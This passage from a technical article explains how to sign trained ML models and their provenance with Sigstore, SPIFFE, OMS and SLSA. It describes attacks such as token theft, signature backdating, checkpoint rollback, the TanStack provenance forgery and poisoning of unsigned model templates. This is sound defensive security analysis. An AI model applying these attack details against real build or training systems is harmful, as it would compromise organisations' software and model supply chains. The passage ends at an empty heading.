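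By contrast, `slurmd` runs jobs submitted directly to Slurm on the same cluster, and the batch script is their authoritative specification. The same is true of jobs run under the Slurm operator, a related tool covered in SchedMD's *Slurm BoF SC25* (2025), which runs Slurm's components as pods on Kubernetes. Under the operator, a training process runs inside the pod that contains `slurmd`. Kubernetes issues its token or certificate for that pod, so every Slurm job the pod ran would have the same credential.

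## Keyless signing with Sigstore, and what its certificates keep of an identity

A training job can sign with Sigstore if it has an OIDC token. A Kubernetes pod gets one from the API server, and a Slurm job can get one through SPIRE. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, exchanges the token for a certificate, and a later verifier sees only the certificate. Fulcio copies the whole SPIFFE ID from a SPIRE token. It copies much less from a Kubernetes token and omits the pod's UID, the only claim a verifier could use to trace the certificate to the job specification.

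### One signature, step by step

Suppose that one worker of the 21-day job has written the finished model and runs Cosign, Sigstore's command-line signing program. Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview* describes how Cosign gets a certificate, which takes up most of the process:

1. Cosign creates a key pair in memory and reads the pod's token, which must have the audience `sigstore`.
2. Cosign uses the new private key to sign the token's `sub` claim, `system:serviceaccount:research:trainer`. It sends Fulcio the token, the public key and this signature, which proves that it has the private key.
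3. Fulcio looks for the token's issuer in its own configuration. If the issuer is listed, Fulcio downloads the issuer's public keys and checks the token.
4. Fulcio checks the signature from step 2 with the public key that Cosign sent.
5. Fulcio prepares a certificate containing the public key, the signer's name and the issuer's address. The name goes in a field called the subject alternative name (SAN), and the issuer goes in an extension, which is an additional field.
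6. Fulcio sends a preliminary, deliberately unusable version of the certificate to a certificate transparency log, an append-only list of the certificates it has issued. The log returns a signed promise to include it. Fulcio adds the promise to the final certificate and returns it to Cosign.
7. Cosign signs the model's hash and discards the private key.
8. Cosign sends the hash, signature and certificate to Rekor, a separate log of signatures, and gets a timestamp.

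The certificate is valid for 10 minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*, and hashing a large model can take longer than that. At 500 MB per second, hashing 500 GB takes about 17 minutes, so the signing program should hash the files before it requests the certificate.

The proof in step 2 prevents someone from getting a certificate for another person's public key. It doesn't protect against a stolen token, because a thief can create a new key pair and read the `sub` claim from the token. Like any outside service that checks only published keys, Fulcio accepts a copied token until it expires, even after the pod is deleted. A certificate issued just before the token expires can last up to 10 minutes more, so a thief could misuse even a 10-minute token for about 20 minutes.

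### Verification after the certificate expires

Verifiers usually reject an expired certificate. For signed files, that would require certificates that last for months or years, and signers would have to sign old files again from time to time. Sigstore's *Timestamps* describes the alternative, which is to check whether the certificate was valid at the time of signing. If a certificate is valid from time t and the signature's timestamp is s, the signature passes this check when

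t ≤ s ≤ t + 10 minutes

A signature timestamped 14:03 under a certificate issued at 14:02 therefore still passes years later.

Cosign can save the signature, the certificate and the evidence from the logs in one file, called a bundle. A verifier who has the model and its bundle could run:

```shell
cosign verify-blob \
  --trusted-root=trusted-root.json \
  --bundle=model.bundle \
  --certificate-oidc-issuer=https://cluster.example.com \
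  --certificate-identity=https://kubernetes.io/namespaces/research/serviceaccounts/trainer \
  model.safetensors
```

The file `trusted-root.json` contains the keys of the Sigstore services that the verifier trusts. The last two options, `--certificate-oidc-issuer` and `--certificate-identity`, specify the expected issuer and SAN.

All this depends on a reliable timestamp. The first version of Rekor takes the time from its own clock and doesn't include it in the append-only data, so the operator could change it without anyone noticing. An attacker who had kept a signing key could then make a signature created long after the certificate expired look valid. With Rekor v2, clients get the time from a separate timestamp authority, which signs it together with the signature's hash, so the log operator alone can no longer backdate a signature.

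The timestamp shows when the signature existed, but not when the model was trained. A colleague could sign a year-old file under `trainer` today, and every check would succeed.

### What the logs add

Without logs, someone who stole a token could sign a file and show it only to the intended victim. Sigstore's clients expect evidence that both the certificate and the signature are in a log, so the thief has to leave a record that the owner of the identity can find. Sigstore's *Threat Model* recommends that all signers monitor the logs for unexpected uses of their identity. The security firm Trail of Bits has been preparing a monitoring tool, `rekor-monitor`, for production use. The tool can alert a software package's maintainers to new signatures related to the package, according to the firm's *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025).

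A platform team could monitor signatures by `trainer` in the same way. The shared account signs for many jobs, so another signature isn't suspicious by itself. The team would need to check each entry against its own list of finished models and their hashes, and investigate any entry whose hash isn't on the list.

Monitoring detects misuse only after it happens. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, Fulcio treats a valid token from a trusted issuer as sufficient proof of identity. An attacker who controls the cluster's token-signing key can therefore get a certificate for any service account in the cluster, and one who controls Fulcio can issue a certificate for any identity from any issuer. Both attacks leave entries in the logs, but they go unnoticed unless someone checks for those entries.

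### What the logs reveal, and private instances

Anyone can read the public logs. An entry for the 21-day job would show the cluster's issuer address, the namespace `research`, the account `trainer`, the model's hash and the time of signing. A competitor could count the entries to see how often the team signs models. Somebody with a leaked copy of an unreleased model could hash it, find the entry and confirm where the model came from. A SPIFFE ID such as `spiffe://example.com/research/finetune` would also reveal a project's name. Sigstore has raised a similar concern about individuals, who may not want their name publicly linked to everything they sign and may change their minds after the log has recorded the link.

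Many clusters can't use Sigstore's public service because Fulcio accepts only issuers listed in its configuration. The public configuration covers Kubernetes clusters run by Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but not a private cluster at `https://cluster.example.com`. GitLab installations that customers host themselves have the same problem, and GitLab's *Sign artifacts and container images with self-hosted Sigstore* tells those customers to run their own Fulcio, Rekor and certificate transparency log. Many organisations already run all of Sigstore's components privately, according to Chainguard's *Busting 5 Sigstore Myths*, which lists insider attacks among the threats organisations raise most often.

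GitLab's guide shows how a private instance can appear to work while producing signatures that nobody can verify later:

- If Fulcio runs without a certificate transparency log, signing succeeds but Cosign rejects the signatures at verification.
- By default, Rekor creates a new signing key and an empty log every time it starts. A restart makes the verifiers' copy of its public key out of date.
- If the operator keeps the key but doesn't fix the log's ID, signing continues after a restart, but Rekor no longer returns the earlier entries.

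A model may need verification years after training, so the operator should fix the key and log ID before the first signature and back up the keys and the log.

Flaws in Fulcio matter more when it runs inside the cluster. By default, Kubernetes shows its public keys only to service accounts in the cluster, so Fulcio has to send its own token to fetch them. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-49478*, Fulcio versions up to 1.8.5 could attach that token to requests to other hosts. A malicious or compromised issuer could use the flaw to steal the token or to substitute its own public keys, which would let it forge identities. Version 1.8.6 fixes the flaw, and older versions have no known workaround.

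A private instance also gives outsiders weaker evidence. If the same organisation runs the cluster, Fulcio and both logs, it could issue a certificate for a job that never ran and enter it in its own log. Outside monitors would make this riskier, but they would see the details the organisation wanted to keep private. An outside timestamp authority is easier to add. It needs only a hash of the signature, so it learns nothing about the job, and it prevents the organisation from backdating signatures later.

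### What Fulcio copies from a Kubernetes token

Sigstore's *OIDC Usage in Fulcio* includes the pod's name and UID among the claims that a Kubernetes token must contain. But Fulcio builds the SAN from just the namespace and the service account's name:

```
https://kubernetes.io/namespaces/research/serviceaccounts/trainer
```

The source code confirms that nothing else about the pod reaches the certificate. In Fulcio 1.6.5, Sigstore's *principal.go* (2022) reads the pod's name and UID from the token but never uses them, and writes only the SAN and the issuer to the certificate. Sigstore's *Releases* lists no change to this in later versions up to 1.8.4 (December 2025). Fulcio also drops the service account's UID, so if an administrator deleted `trainer` and created a new account with the same name, certificates for the two would be indistinguishable.

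In Chainguard's *Zero-friction “keyless signing” with Kubernetes*, a Kubernetes Job called `check-oidc` signs a container image on Amazon's cloud. Cosign then prints the identity in the certificate, which includes the cluster's issuer address, the namespace `default` and the service account `ecr-pusher`, but not the Job.

The SAN doesn't identify the cluster either, since it begins with `https://kubernetes.io` for every cluster. Fulcio can accept any issuer that matches a pattern, such as Sigstore's example for Amazon's Kubernetes service, `https://oidc.eks.*.amazonaws.com/id/*`. Under that pattern, anyone with an Amazon cluster could create a namespace called `research` and an account called `trainer`, and get a certificate with the same SAN as a real training job. Verifiers therefore have to check the issuer as well. That check can't distinguish clusters that share an internal issuer address,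 such as `https://kubernetes.default.svc`, so each cluster that signs models needs a unique one.

Losing the UID breaks the only link between a Kubernetes token and the specification digest. The control plane may have a complete record of which pod ran which specification, but a verifier with this certificate can't determine which pod to look up. The signing time can help a little. If the record shows that only the 21-day job had pods running under `trainer` at 14:03, the signature probably came from that job. But someone could also have signed with a token copied from another pod or requested directly from the API server.

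### What Fulcio copies from a SPIFFE token

Fulcio puts the complete SPIFFE ID in the certificate's SAN. If the ID's path contains a Job UID, as in `spiffe://example.com/job/<Job UID>`, the verifier can use it to look up the specification digest. The SAN also shows which organisation the identity belongs to. Fulcio's configuration sets a trust domain for the issuer, and the domain in the token's `sub` claim must match it exactly, so another organisation's issuer can't obtain names under `example.com`.

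The job has to present a JWT-SVID, the kind of SPIFFE document that works as an OIDC token. Fulcio requires an issuer address in the token, so SPIRE's operator must set one and publish the signing keys there. JWT-SVIDs usually last a few minutes at most, so the job should request one immediately before signing.

Fulcio copies only the SPIFFE ID and the issuer from a SPIFFE token into the certificate. SPIRL, a commercial SPIFFE implementation, can add a pod's UID to the token as an extra claim, but Fulcio leaves that claim out. An operator who wants the UID in the certificate has to include it in the SPIFFE ID.

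### What Fulcio copies from a build service's token

Fulcio keeps far more from build services, which run a project's build and test instructions automatically. In GitHub Actions, a common build service, a file of these instructions is called a workflow. One workflow can call another, so a team's own workflow might start the build and then use a shared workflow, maintained by someone else, to sign the result. Sigstore has separate extensions for the two, using "build config" for the instructions that start the run and "build signer" for the instructions that sign.

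Each extension has a number that begins with 1.3.6.1.4.1.57264.1, so `.19` in this table stands for 1.3.6.1.4.1.57264.1.19:

| Certificate field | Kubernetes token | SPIFFE token | GitHub Actions token |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAN | Namespace and service account | SPIFFE ID | Signing workflow, with its branch or tag |
| `.8` Issuer | The cluster | The SPIFFE issuer | GitHub Actions |
| `.9` Build Signer URI | None | None | Signing workflow, with its branch or tag |
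| `.10` Build Signer Digest | None | None | Commit of the signing workflow |
| `.11` Runner Environment | None | None | Whether GitHub or the customer hosts the machine |
| `.13` Source Repository Digest | None | None | Commit that the run was based on |
| `.18` Build Config URI | None | None | Workflow that started the run |
| `.19` Build Config Digest | None | None | Commit of that workflow |
| `.20` Build Trigger | None | None | Event that started the run, such as a code change |
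| `.21` Run Invocation URI | None | None | Address of the run, with its attempt number |

Build Config Digest is the closest match in these certificates to a specification digest. On GitHub it is a commit ID, a hash that identifies one version of everything in a repository, so it covers the workflow file and any scripts stored with it. By comparison, d for the 21-day job covers only the text of the specification. Build Config Digest also changes whenever anyone edits an unrelated file in the repository. It doesn't cover some inputs, such as values that a user enters when starting a workflow by hand. Build Trigger would show the manual start but not those values.

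The Run Invocation URI distinguishes two runs of the same build instructions, as the Job's UID does for a training job. Because GitHub's address includes the attempt number, a verifier can also tell a rerun from the original. The verifier can use the address to look up details of the run only while the build service keeps them.

Other build services provide less:

| Build service | Build Config Digest (`.19`) | Source commit (`.13`) | Run Invocation URI (`.21`) |
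|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | Yes | Yes | Run and attempt |
| GitLab | Yes | Yes | Job |
| Buildkite | No | Yes | Build and job |
| Codefresh | No | No | Build |
| CircleCI | No | No | Workflow and job |

A Sigstore certificate for a CircleCI run identifies the run but not the commit it used, so a verifier would have to get the commit from CircleCI's records.

Fulcio can copy these details because the build service puts them in the token, and the person running the build can't edit them. This meets the naming condition, and the instructions are fixed too because a commit can't change. A training cluster can't simply use the same identity, though. If a GitHub workflow submits the 21-day job to Kubernetes, the token still belongs to the workflow, not the pods. The workflow could sign the specification on day 1, but if it signed the model on day 21, it would be signing a file that another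 system produced.

Operators can change what Fulcio copies from build services without changing Fulcio's code. Each service has templates in the configuration file that map claims to the SAN and the extensions. Sigstore's *Fulcio Streamlines Onboarding for CI Identity Providers* explains that adding a service no longer requires a new release. The mappings for Kubernetes and SPIFFE tokens, however, are fixed in the code. An organisation that runs its own token issuer for training jobs could use the templates to put a specification digest in an extension.

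The templates need maintenance because issuers change their tokens. The claim `oidc.circleci.com/pipeline-id` identifies a pipeline run in CircleCI's older tokens but the pipeline's definition in the newest version, according to CircleCI's *Using OpenID Connect tokens in jobs*. A template written for the older tokens would put a different kind of ID in the certificate after a switch to the newest version. GitLab tells operators of private instances to compare their copy of the templates with Sigstore's periodically.

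### Stable names and run-specific facts

Putting the Job's UID in the SPIFFE ID, and so in the SAN, conflicts with Sigstore's advice. Verifiers use the SAN to decide which signatures to accept, usually by writing a rule before the signature exists. Sigstore suggests testing a possible SAN by asking what value a user would give to Cosign's `--certificate-identity` option. If the SAN includes a random ID that changes with every run, the user can't know the value in advance. They would probably write a pattern that matches every run, so the ID wouldn't restrict which signatures they accept.

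A deployment system might accept models only from the training cluster. With per-job SPIFFE IDs, its rule would need a pattern like `spiffe://example.com/job/.*`, which accepts a model signed by any job from any team. Matching a stable name such as `spiffe://example.com/research/finetune` would be stricter in practice, even though the name is less specific than a per-job ID.

Sigstore explains how it chose a SAN for GitHub Actions by considering several possible names:

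| Possible SAN | Sigstore's assessment |
|---|---|
| The repository | Too broad, because it could cover any workflow in the repository, perhaps even one started by an outsider's proposed change |
| The token's subject | Slightly too broad, because it doesn't distinguish between workflows |
| The signing workflow, with its branch or tag | Chosen |
| The workflow that started the run | Slightly too narrow, because teams that share a signing workflow would need separate rules |
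| The ID of one job run | Too narrow, because it changes every time |

By the same reasoning, the SAN `research/trainer` is too broad for a training job. Sigstore also advises that one resource shouldn't be able to use another's SAN, but a colleague who can start pods in `research` can use this SAN.

The build services' certificates contain both a stable name and a specific one. Healy, a developer at Buildkite, included a complete example when proposing an addition to Fulcio. The SAN identifies a pipeline, `https://buildkite.com/yob-opensource/oidc-signing-experiment`, and stays the same for every build. Extension `.13` contains the source commit, and `.21` contains the address of build 35 and the job within it. A verifier can accept signatures from the pipeline with one permanent rule, then use the extensions to investigate a particular file or reject a commit with a known fault.

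A certificate for a training job could follow the same pattern, with a name such as `research/finetune` in the SAN and the specification digest and Job UID in extensions. Fulcio's present SPIFFE mapping does not support this, because the only extension it writes is the issuer. An organisation using it has to choose between a name shared across jobs and a separate name for each job. Per-job names are reasonable if a person investigates each important model and first looks up its job in the control plane's record, but they work poorly for a system that has to accept new models automatically.

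The extensions also have no effect unless verifiers check them. The verification command in GitLab's guide, like the one for the training job above, checks only the issuer and the SAN, so it would accept a signature from any commit on the right branch.

### CircleCI's mark for jobs with shell access

A commit ID is good evidence of what a build did only if nobody interfered with the build. CircleCI lets users rerun a job with SSH, usually to find out why it failed, and this gives them a command line on the machine where the job runs. They can change files or sign something unrelated, and the resulting certificate would still have the right project name.

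CircleCI's tokens therefore include a claim, `oidc.circleci.com/ssh-rerun`, that is true when someone started the job with this feature. CircleCI's *OIDC rerun claim in OIDC* suggests using it in access rules for cloud services. Fulcio began accepting CircleCI's tokens in December 2025, as Amihod (2025) announced in *Sign OCI containers & other artifacts using Sigstore Cosign & CircleCI OIDC tokens*. When the claim is true, Fulcio writes `ssh-rerun` in the certificate's Runner Environment extension, `.11`, and Sigstore advises against trusting such a certificate. A verifier can then refuse the signature if its policy checks the extension.

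CircleCI warns that if a user reruns a job with SSH, later reruns of the workflow containing that job also have SSH enabled, even if the project has turned the feature off. The claim's definition covers jobs "started using the SSH rerun feature", which might not include these later runs. An organisation that relies on the claim should test that case.

Kubernetes has no equivalent, because a pod's token doesn't show whether anyone has opened a shell in the pod. If an administrator opened one on day 12, Fulcio would still issue the same certificate on day 21. The API server's audit log may show the session, but a verifier who has only the certificate has no reason to check the log and no pod UID to search for.

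## Signing the finished model: from inside the job or from the control plane

Cosign's `verify-blob` command checks one file, but a finished model is usually a directory. It contains the weights, which may fill a hundred files, a configuration file, a tokenizer that splits text into pieces, and often a template that arranges a user's messages for the model. Signing all of these together is fairly easy, but deciding who should sign them is harder. If the training job signs its own output, the researcher's code has access to the credential, whereas a control-plane component would have to determine what the job produced.

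### One signature for a whole directory

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a format for signing such a directory, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a manifest that lists every file with its hash, and one signature that covers the whole list. For the 21-day job, the manifest could begin:

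```
config.json                         sha256:<hash>
chat_template.jinja                 sha256:<hash>
tokenizer.json                      sha256:<hash>
model-00001-of-00100.safetensors    sha256:<hash>
```

The signing program puts the manifest inside three layers, according to Sigstore's *model-signing* (2025):

| Layer | What it adds |
|---|---|
| In-toto statement | A standard structure for claims about files, which SLSA provenance also uses |
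| DSSE envelope | The signature over the statement |
| Sigstore bundle | The certificate and the evidence from the logs |

DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope) keeps the manifest and signature in one file, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. That file sits beside the model's own files, which stay unchanged. To verify the model, a program checks the signature, hashes the directory again and compares the new manifest with the signed one.

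Signing the whole directory matters because an attacker may not need to touch the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested conjunctive poisoning, an attack that works through templates and similar files, on releases in which the developer had signed only some files, such as the weights. Partial signing did not protect the model's behaviour. Signing the entire release and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but open model hubs rarely do this, according to the same paper.

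An OMS manifest lists a model's files but doesn't record how they were made. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* calls trusted provenance for machine learning "a future step". The researcher could include a copy of the job specification in the signed directory, but it would still be only the researcher's claim. The identity in the certificate is therefore the only part of an OMS signature that can link the model to a job.

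### Signing at upload or during training

Version 1.0 of the signing software came out in April 2025. NVIDIA now signs all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog, according to HiddenLayer, an AI security company that helped develop the format. Google has tested OMS on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that signs each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity.

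An upload signature makes it harder for a stranger to publish a model under a company's name, but it doesn't verify where the uploader got the files. If the researcher uploads the output of the 21-day job a week after training, someone could have replaced the weights on shared storage during that week, and Kaggle would sign the replacement.

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, by OMS developers Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), therefore recommends signing earlier, during training, and checking the signature at every later use, including when the model becomes the starting point for another. Sigstore proposes building this into the training software, so that calling `model.save()` produces a signed model with no extra work for the developer. The training workflow would get a certificate for its workload identity that lasts just long enough to sign one model.

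The software doesn't yet make this automatic for the 21-day job. Sigstore lists four platforms that it supports for automated signing with workload identities: GitHub Actions, GitLab, Google Cloud and Buildkite. On a private Kubernetes cluster, `train.py` would have to read the pod's token file, pass the token to the signing library and use a configuration file that points to the organisation's own Fulcio and Rekor.

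### How long hashing takes

Computing a signature takes almost no time, even for a very large model, but the program first has to read and hash every byte. In an early benchmark, Sigstore took 12.2 seconds to sign Falcon-7B, a 14 GB model, on a machine with 48 virtual processors, or about 1.1 GB per second. Another early table from Sigstore gives 2.1 seconds for the same model, possibly because the software can also split files into 1 GB pieces and hash them in parallel. A 500 GB model would take about 7 minutes at the slower rate and 75 seconds at the faster one, if the storage can supply data that fast.

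Other reported hashing times are longer. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) say in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that hashing a 100 GB model with SHA-256 on a CPU can take several minutes. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) found in *Sentry* that GPT2-XL, which has about 1.6 billion parameters, took 34 seconds to save and up to 26 more to hash, depending on the hash function.

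Gan and Ghodsi moved the hashing to the GPU. An ordinary hash function processes a file from start to finish, so they used a Merkle tree, in which the GPU hashes many small blocks at the same time and then combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. Their fastest version was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the CPU. The gain was largest for SHA-3. It was smaller for SHA-256 because modern CPUs have special instructions for it.

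GPU hashing also improves security because the job can hash a checkpoint while it is still in GPU memory, before anyone with access to the storage can alter it. But a Merkle tree produces a different value from an ordinary hash of the saved file, so a verifier has to use the same method. OMS software currently hashes only files and pieces of files.

### Signing checkpoints during the run

A training job needs a certificate only when it has something to sign. Covering a 21-day job continuously would take 3,024 ten-minute certificates, but if the job signs only the finished model, one certificate on day 21 is enough.

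The checkpoints need protection too, because the job reads one back whenever it restarts. Someone who can write to the shared volume could alter a checkpoint on day 14 and wait for a node to fail. The finished model would then contain the change, and the signature on day 21 would still be valid.

If the job saves a checkpoint every hour, it makes 504 of them and needs a fresh certificate for each. As with the finished model, it should hash the files before it reads its token and requests the certificate. It can then store the bundle beside the checkpoint.

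Signing also makes the job depend on Fulcio and Rekor. Stopping 512 GPUs because a log is offline would be expensive, so the job should keep the manifest in memory and try again later. It shouldn't hash the files again when it retries, since someone may have altered them during the delay. On a public log, 504 entries would reveal how often the job saves and when it pauses, which is another reason to use a private instance.

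### Sixty-four workers and one signature

Large jobs usually save sharded checkpoints, in which each worker writes its own part of the model and the optimizer's state. All 64 workers run as `trainer`, so their certificates would have the same name and issuer, and a verifier couldn't tell worker 0's signature from worker 17's.

If each worker signed its own shard, the job would produce 64 × 504 = 32,256 signatures, and none would record which shards belong together. An attacker could combine worker 5's shard from hour 100 with the other workers' shards from hour 101, and every signature would still be valid.

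One worker should therefore sign a manifest that covers the complete checkpoint. Suppose a checkpoint is 1,024 GB, or 16 GB per worker. If worker 0 read all the shards back from storage at 1.1 GB per second, hashing would take about 15 minutes of every hour. The hashes would also include any changes made to the shards on the volume after the other workers wrote them.

A better method is for each worker to hash its own shard as it writes it, which takes about 15 seconds, and send the path and hash to worker 0. Worker 0 waits for all 64 entries, checks that they come from the same training step, and signs one manifest. OMS suits this method because its manifest lists a separate hash for each file, and the software already hashes and signs in separate steps. The researcher would still have to write code to collect the hashes. The workers should also authenticate each other, or another pod could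 send worker 0 a false entry.

Only worker 0 needs the signing token, but a plain Job gives it to all 64 pods. With a JobSet, the researcher could put the signer in a separate Job with its own template and service account, so the other workers would have no signing token for an attacker to steal.

The finished model needs another signature. At the end of training, the job usually merges the shards, drops the optimizer state and writes the weights in a format that other programs can load. The new files have new hashes, so the last checkpoint's signature doesn't apply to them. But merging is mostly copying and converting numbers, so someone with the signed checkpoint can repeat it and compare the result. Keeping the last checkpoint takes far fewer resources than repeating the training.

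### What a restart changes

When a node fails on day 15, all the workers load the most recent checkpoint. The signatures don't show the restart, because Fulcio leaves out the UID that distinguishes the replacement pod.

The workers should verify the checkpoint's signature before they use it. Each worker can hash its own shard while loading it and compare the result with the signed manifest. A check for `research/trainer` alone isn't enough, because a colleague's checkpoint or an older one from the same job would pass it. An attacker who replaced the day-15 checkpoint with one from day 3 could make the job repeat 12 days of work, or bring back a fault the researcher had already corrected.

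One remedy is to link the checkpoints. Each checkpoint directory could contain a small file with the Job's UID, the training step and the hash of the previous checkpoint's manifest. Worker 0's signature would cover that file along with the others. This would form a chain from the first checkpoint to the last, and a checkpoint from another job wouldn't fit into it.

The chain can branch. If the node fails 40 minutes after the hour-340 checkpoint, the job repeats those 40 minutes and may not get exactly the same numbers. If the hour-341 checkpoint later turns out to be unreadable, the job goes back to hour 340 again and produces a second, different hour-341 checkpoint. Both have valid signatures, and the links show which one led to the finished model.

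A failure can also interrupt signing, leaving 64 complete shards without a bundle. The restarted job should treat that checkpoint as unfinished and use the last signed one, even though this wastes up to an hour of training. To detect a deliberate rollback, the job must also identify the newest signed checkpoint. New pods start without this information, and an attacker who can write to the volume can delete the later bundles, so the job would have to get it from Rekor or from a record that the control plane keeps.

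### What a signature from inside the job proves

An in-job signature proves that someone with the job's identity signed the model's exact bytes at about the time in the timestamp. If the verifier trusts everyone who can obtain that identity, the signature protects the model from changes on shared storage, on a model hub and during download.

The signature doesn't prove that the job computed the model. The following code signs two directories, leaving out the configuration for the private Sigstore instance:

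```python
import model_signing

# The model that this job trained
model_signing.signing.sign("/output/finetune", "/output/finetune.sig")

# A model that somebody else trained
model_signing.signing.sign("/data/other-model", "/output/other.sig")
```

Both signatures have the same kind of certificate. The library only hashes the directory it receives, so it can't verify that the weights there came from the training run. Automatic signing in `model.save()` has the same limitation, because a script can load somebody else's model and save it.

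Proponents of in-job signing acknowledge part of this. Google says that signing during training lets users trust a model "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". Gan and Ghodsi likewise assume that the signer is honest. These assumptions are reasonable when the main danger is an attacker who alters a good model after training, but a verifier who doubts the researcher or worries about malicious code inside the job can't rely on them.

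An identity bound to the specification would let the verifier check what `train.py` signs, but not code that enters the process without appearing in the specification.

### How attackers signed 84 packages with the right identity

Attackers used this kind of gap on May 11, 2026, when they published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages. SLSA (2026) describes three steps:

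1. The attackers proposed a code change from their own copy of the repository. A misconfigured GitHub workflow ran their code with the real repository's permissions.
2. Their code put altered files into a cache of downloaded packages.
3. TanStack's release workflow later loaded the cache. The malicious code read the workflow's OIDC token from memory and used it to publish and sign the packages.

Each package had validly signed provenance that named the correct repository, workflow and branch. Checking for the expected builder wouldn't have helped, because that builder had produced the packages.

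A training job has similar weak points. It may install Python packages from a shared cache when it starts, or load a starting model in a format that can run code. Google warns that attackers can exploit such formats. Code from either source could read the signing token and sign any file. The specification digest wouldn't reveal the attack unless the specification pinned the packages and the starting model by hash.

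Both workflow runs that published malicious packages failed because one of the workflow's own tests found a problem, but by then the attackers had already used the token. A signer that waited for each run to finish could have refused to sign the output of a failed one.

### SLSA's rule on signing material

Version 1.2 of SLSA has three build levels, and the upper two differ in how well they protect provenance from tenants:

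| | Build Level 2 | Build Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who generates the provenance | The control plane | The control plane |
| Protection against forgery by tenants | Some control, of any strength | Strong resistance |
| Signing material | Should be accessible only to the component that generates the provenance | Must be inaccessible to the environment that runs user-defined steps |
| Isolation between builds | Not required | Required |
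| Output digest | A tenant may supply it | A tenant may supply it |

Keyless signing doesn't meet the Level 3 rule automatically. It leaves no permanent key for a tenant to steal, but a tenant who has the token can create a new key and get a certificate for it. The rule covers any secret material used to authenticate the provenance, and SLSA treats the exposed token in the TanStack attack as a breach of the rule. The build platform didn't meet the Level 3 isolation requirements, although some reports said the packages had valid Level 3 provenance.

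Mounting the signing token in the training container therefore breaks the Level 3 rule if verifiers accept provenance signed by `trainer`. The job can still sign its model with OMS, because an OMS signature is not provenance. Verifiers can use a signature by `trainer` to check that nobody changed the files, but should reject any statement by `trainer` about which specification produced them.

According to SLSA, users at Level 2 trust every developer who can influence the build, while at Level 3 they trust the platform. OWASP's *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a conference talk, makes the same point by placing the Level 3 signer outside the job, and says that most teams who talk about SLSA mean Level 2. One reason is that Level 3, as SLSA's *Build* notes, usually requires significant changes to an existing build platform.

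As an intermediate arrangement, the platform team could run a signing job in its own namespace on the training cluster after the researcher's job ends. Researchers could send the signing job a model but couldn't obtain its token or change its code. GitHub projects can reach Level 3 in a similar way, by calling a shared workflow that they don't control. Users then no longer have to trust each project's developers, but must trust whoever maintains the workflow.

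### A signer that watches the job

Tekton Chains moves signing entirely outside the tenant's control. Google's *Verifiable Supply Chain Metadata for Tekton* (2021) describes it as an "observer" that can run in a separate trust domain from the pipeline.

A training cluster could have a similar program, here called `job-signer`, in a namespace that tenants can't use. For the 21-day job, it would work as follows:

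1. When the Job starts, `job-signer` reads the admitted specification from the API server and computes the specification digest d.
2. During the run, it records each pod's UID, image digest, start and end, and any change to the Job or its pods.
3. When the Job succeeds, it gets the digest of the finished model.
4. It writes a provenance statement containing d, the Job's UID and the model's digest, then signs it with a certificate for its own identity.

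Step 2 differs from Tekton Chains, which takes its snapshot after the run finishes. That is adequate for a ten-minute build. By the end of a 21-day run, the cluster may have deleted the failed pods, and a snapshot of the final state could miss an image that someone changed on day 12 and changed back on day 13.

The certificate would contain the same name for every job:

```
https://kubernetes.io/namespaces/signing/serviceaccounts/job-signer
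```

A verifier can write one permanent rule for this name and read the specification digest from the signed statement. Fulcio omits the pod's UID here too, but this no longer matters because the job's details are in the statement rather than the certificate. This also avoids the choice between a stable name and a separate name for each job.

The observer needs no secret inside the researcher's pods, so malicious code in a training process has no token to steal. A colleague who starts a job under `trainer` also gets provenance, but it contains the digest of the colleague's own specification.

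Signing from the control plane creates a new target for attackers. Someone who takes over `job-signer` can produce convincing provenance for every team's models, whereas a token stolen from one worker is useful only under `trainer`. But one small program is easier to defend than every training script, especially since the program never has to run a tenant's code.

### Where the observer gets the model's digest

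Step 3 is the weak point. The API server has a record of which images the pods ran, but the model never passes through it, since the model goes from the GPUs to storage.

Chains relies on what the pipeline's steps report. In the latest format that Tekton documents, a step can mark a reported file with `isBuildArtifact`. Chains lists marked files as products of the run and treats unmarked files reported this way as by-products. A training job could report all its checkpoints this way and mark only the finished model, but the researcher's code would decide which files to report and which to mark.

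Inputs have the same problem. In one of Tekton's examples, a step called `dummy-clone` prints a repository's address and a commit ID without downloading anything, and Chains would record them as an input. Similarly, the dataset hash in a training job's provenance may be only what `train.py` reported.

SLSA lets tenants report the output digest even at Level 3, and SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* argues that a forged digest "is not a problem". Suppose a malicious build from the repository `evil/my-package` reports the digest of a genuine package that it never built. A verifier rejects the build's provenance because the repository is wrong. Checking the digest would also achieve little, because the malicious build could have produced the genuine package by copying it from input to output.

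The argument is sound if the verifier examines the specification. If a colleague reports the hash of somebody else's model, the provenance will contain the colleague's own specification, and the verifier can reject it. The argument is weaker when the specification is acceptable but malicious code has entered the process. That code can report the hash of a model prepared elsewhere, and the provenance will pair that hash with the approved specification.

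With ordinary software, an independent party may be able to catch this by rebuilding the package and comparing the results. SLSA recommends such rebuilders as a complement to provenance. But repeating the 21-day training job would take 512 × 24 × 21 = 258,048 GPU-hours, and the second model might legitimately differ from the first. Spoczynski and Melara note that randomness and hardware-specific optimizations in machine learning make reproducible builds harder to verify.

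The observer can rely less on the job by reading the model files directly. The platform would create an empty output volume for the job, let only that job's pods write to it, and make it read-only when they finish. `job-signer` would then hash the files, which would take about 7 minutes for 500 GB at the slower benchmark rate. This would establish that one of the job's pods wrote the files, but `job-signer` would need permission to read every team's unreleased models.

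Even then, a pod could have downloaded the files from somewhere else. Blocking all of the job's network traffic except between its workers and to approved storage would limit it to inputs the platform allowed. Google described an early Tekton feature that runs builds without a network, and said that Chains could record which parts of a build had network access. SLSA 1.2 does not require builds to run without a network.

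### Using both signatures

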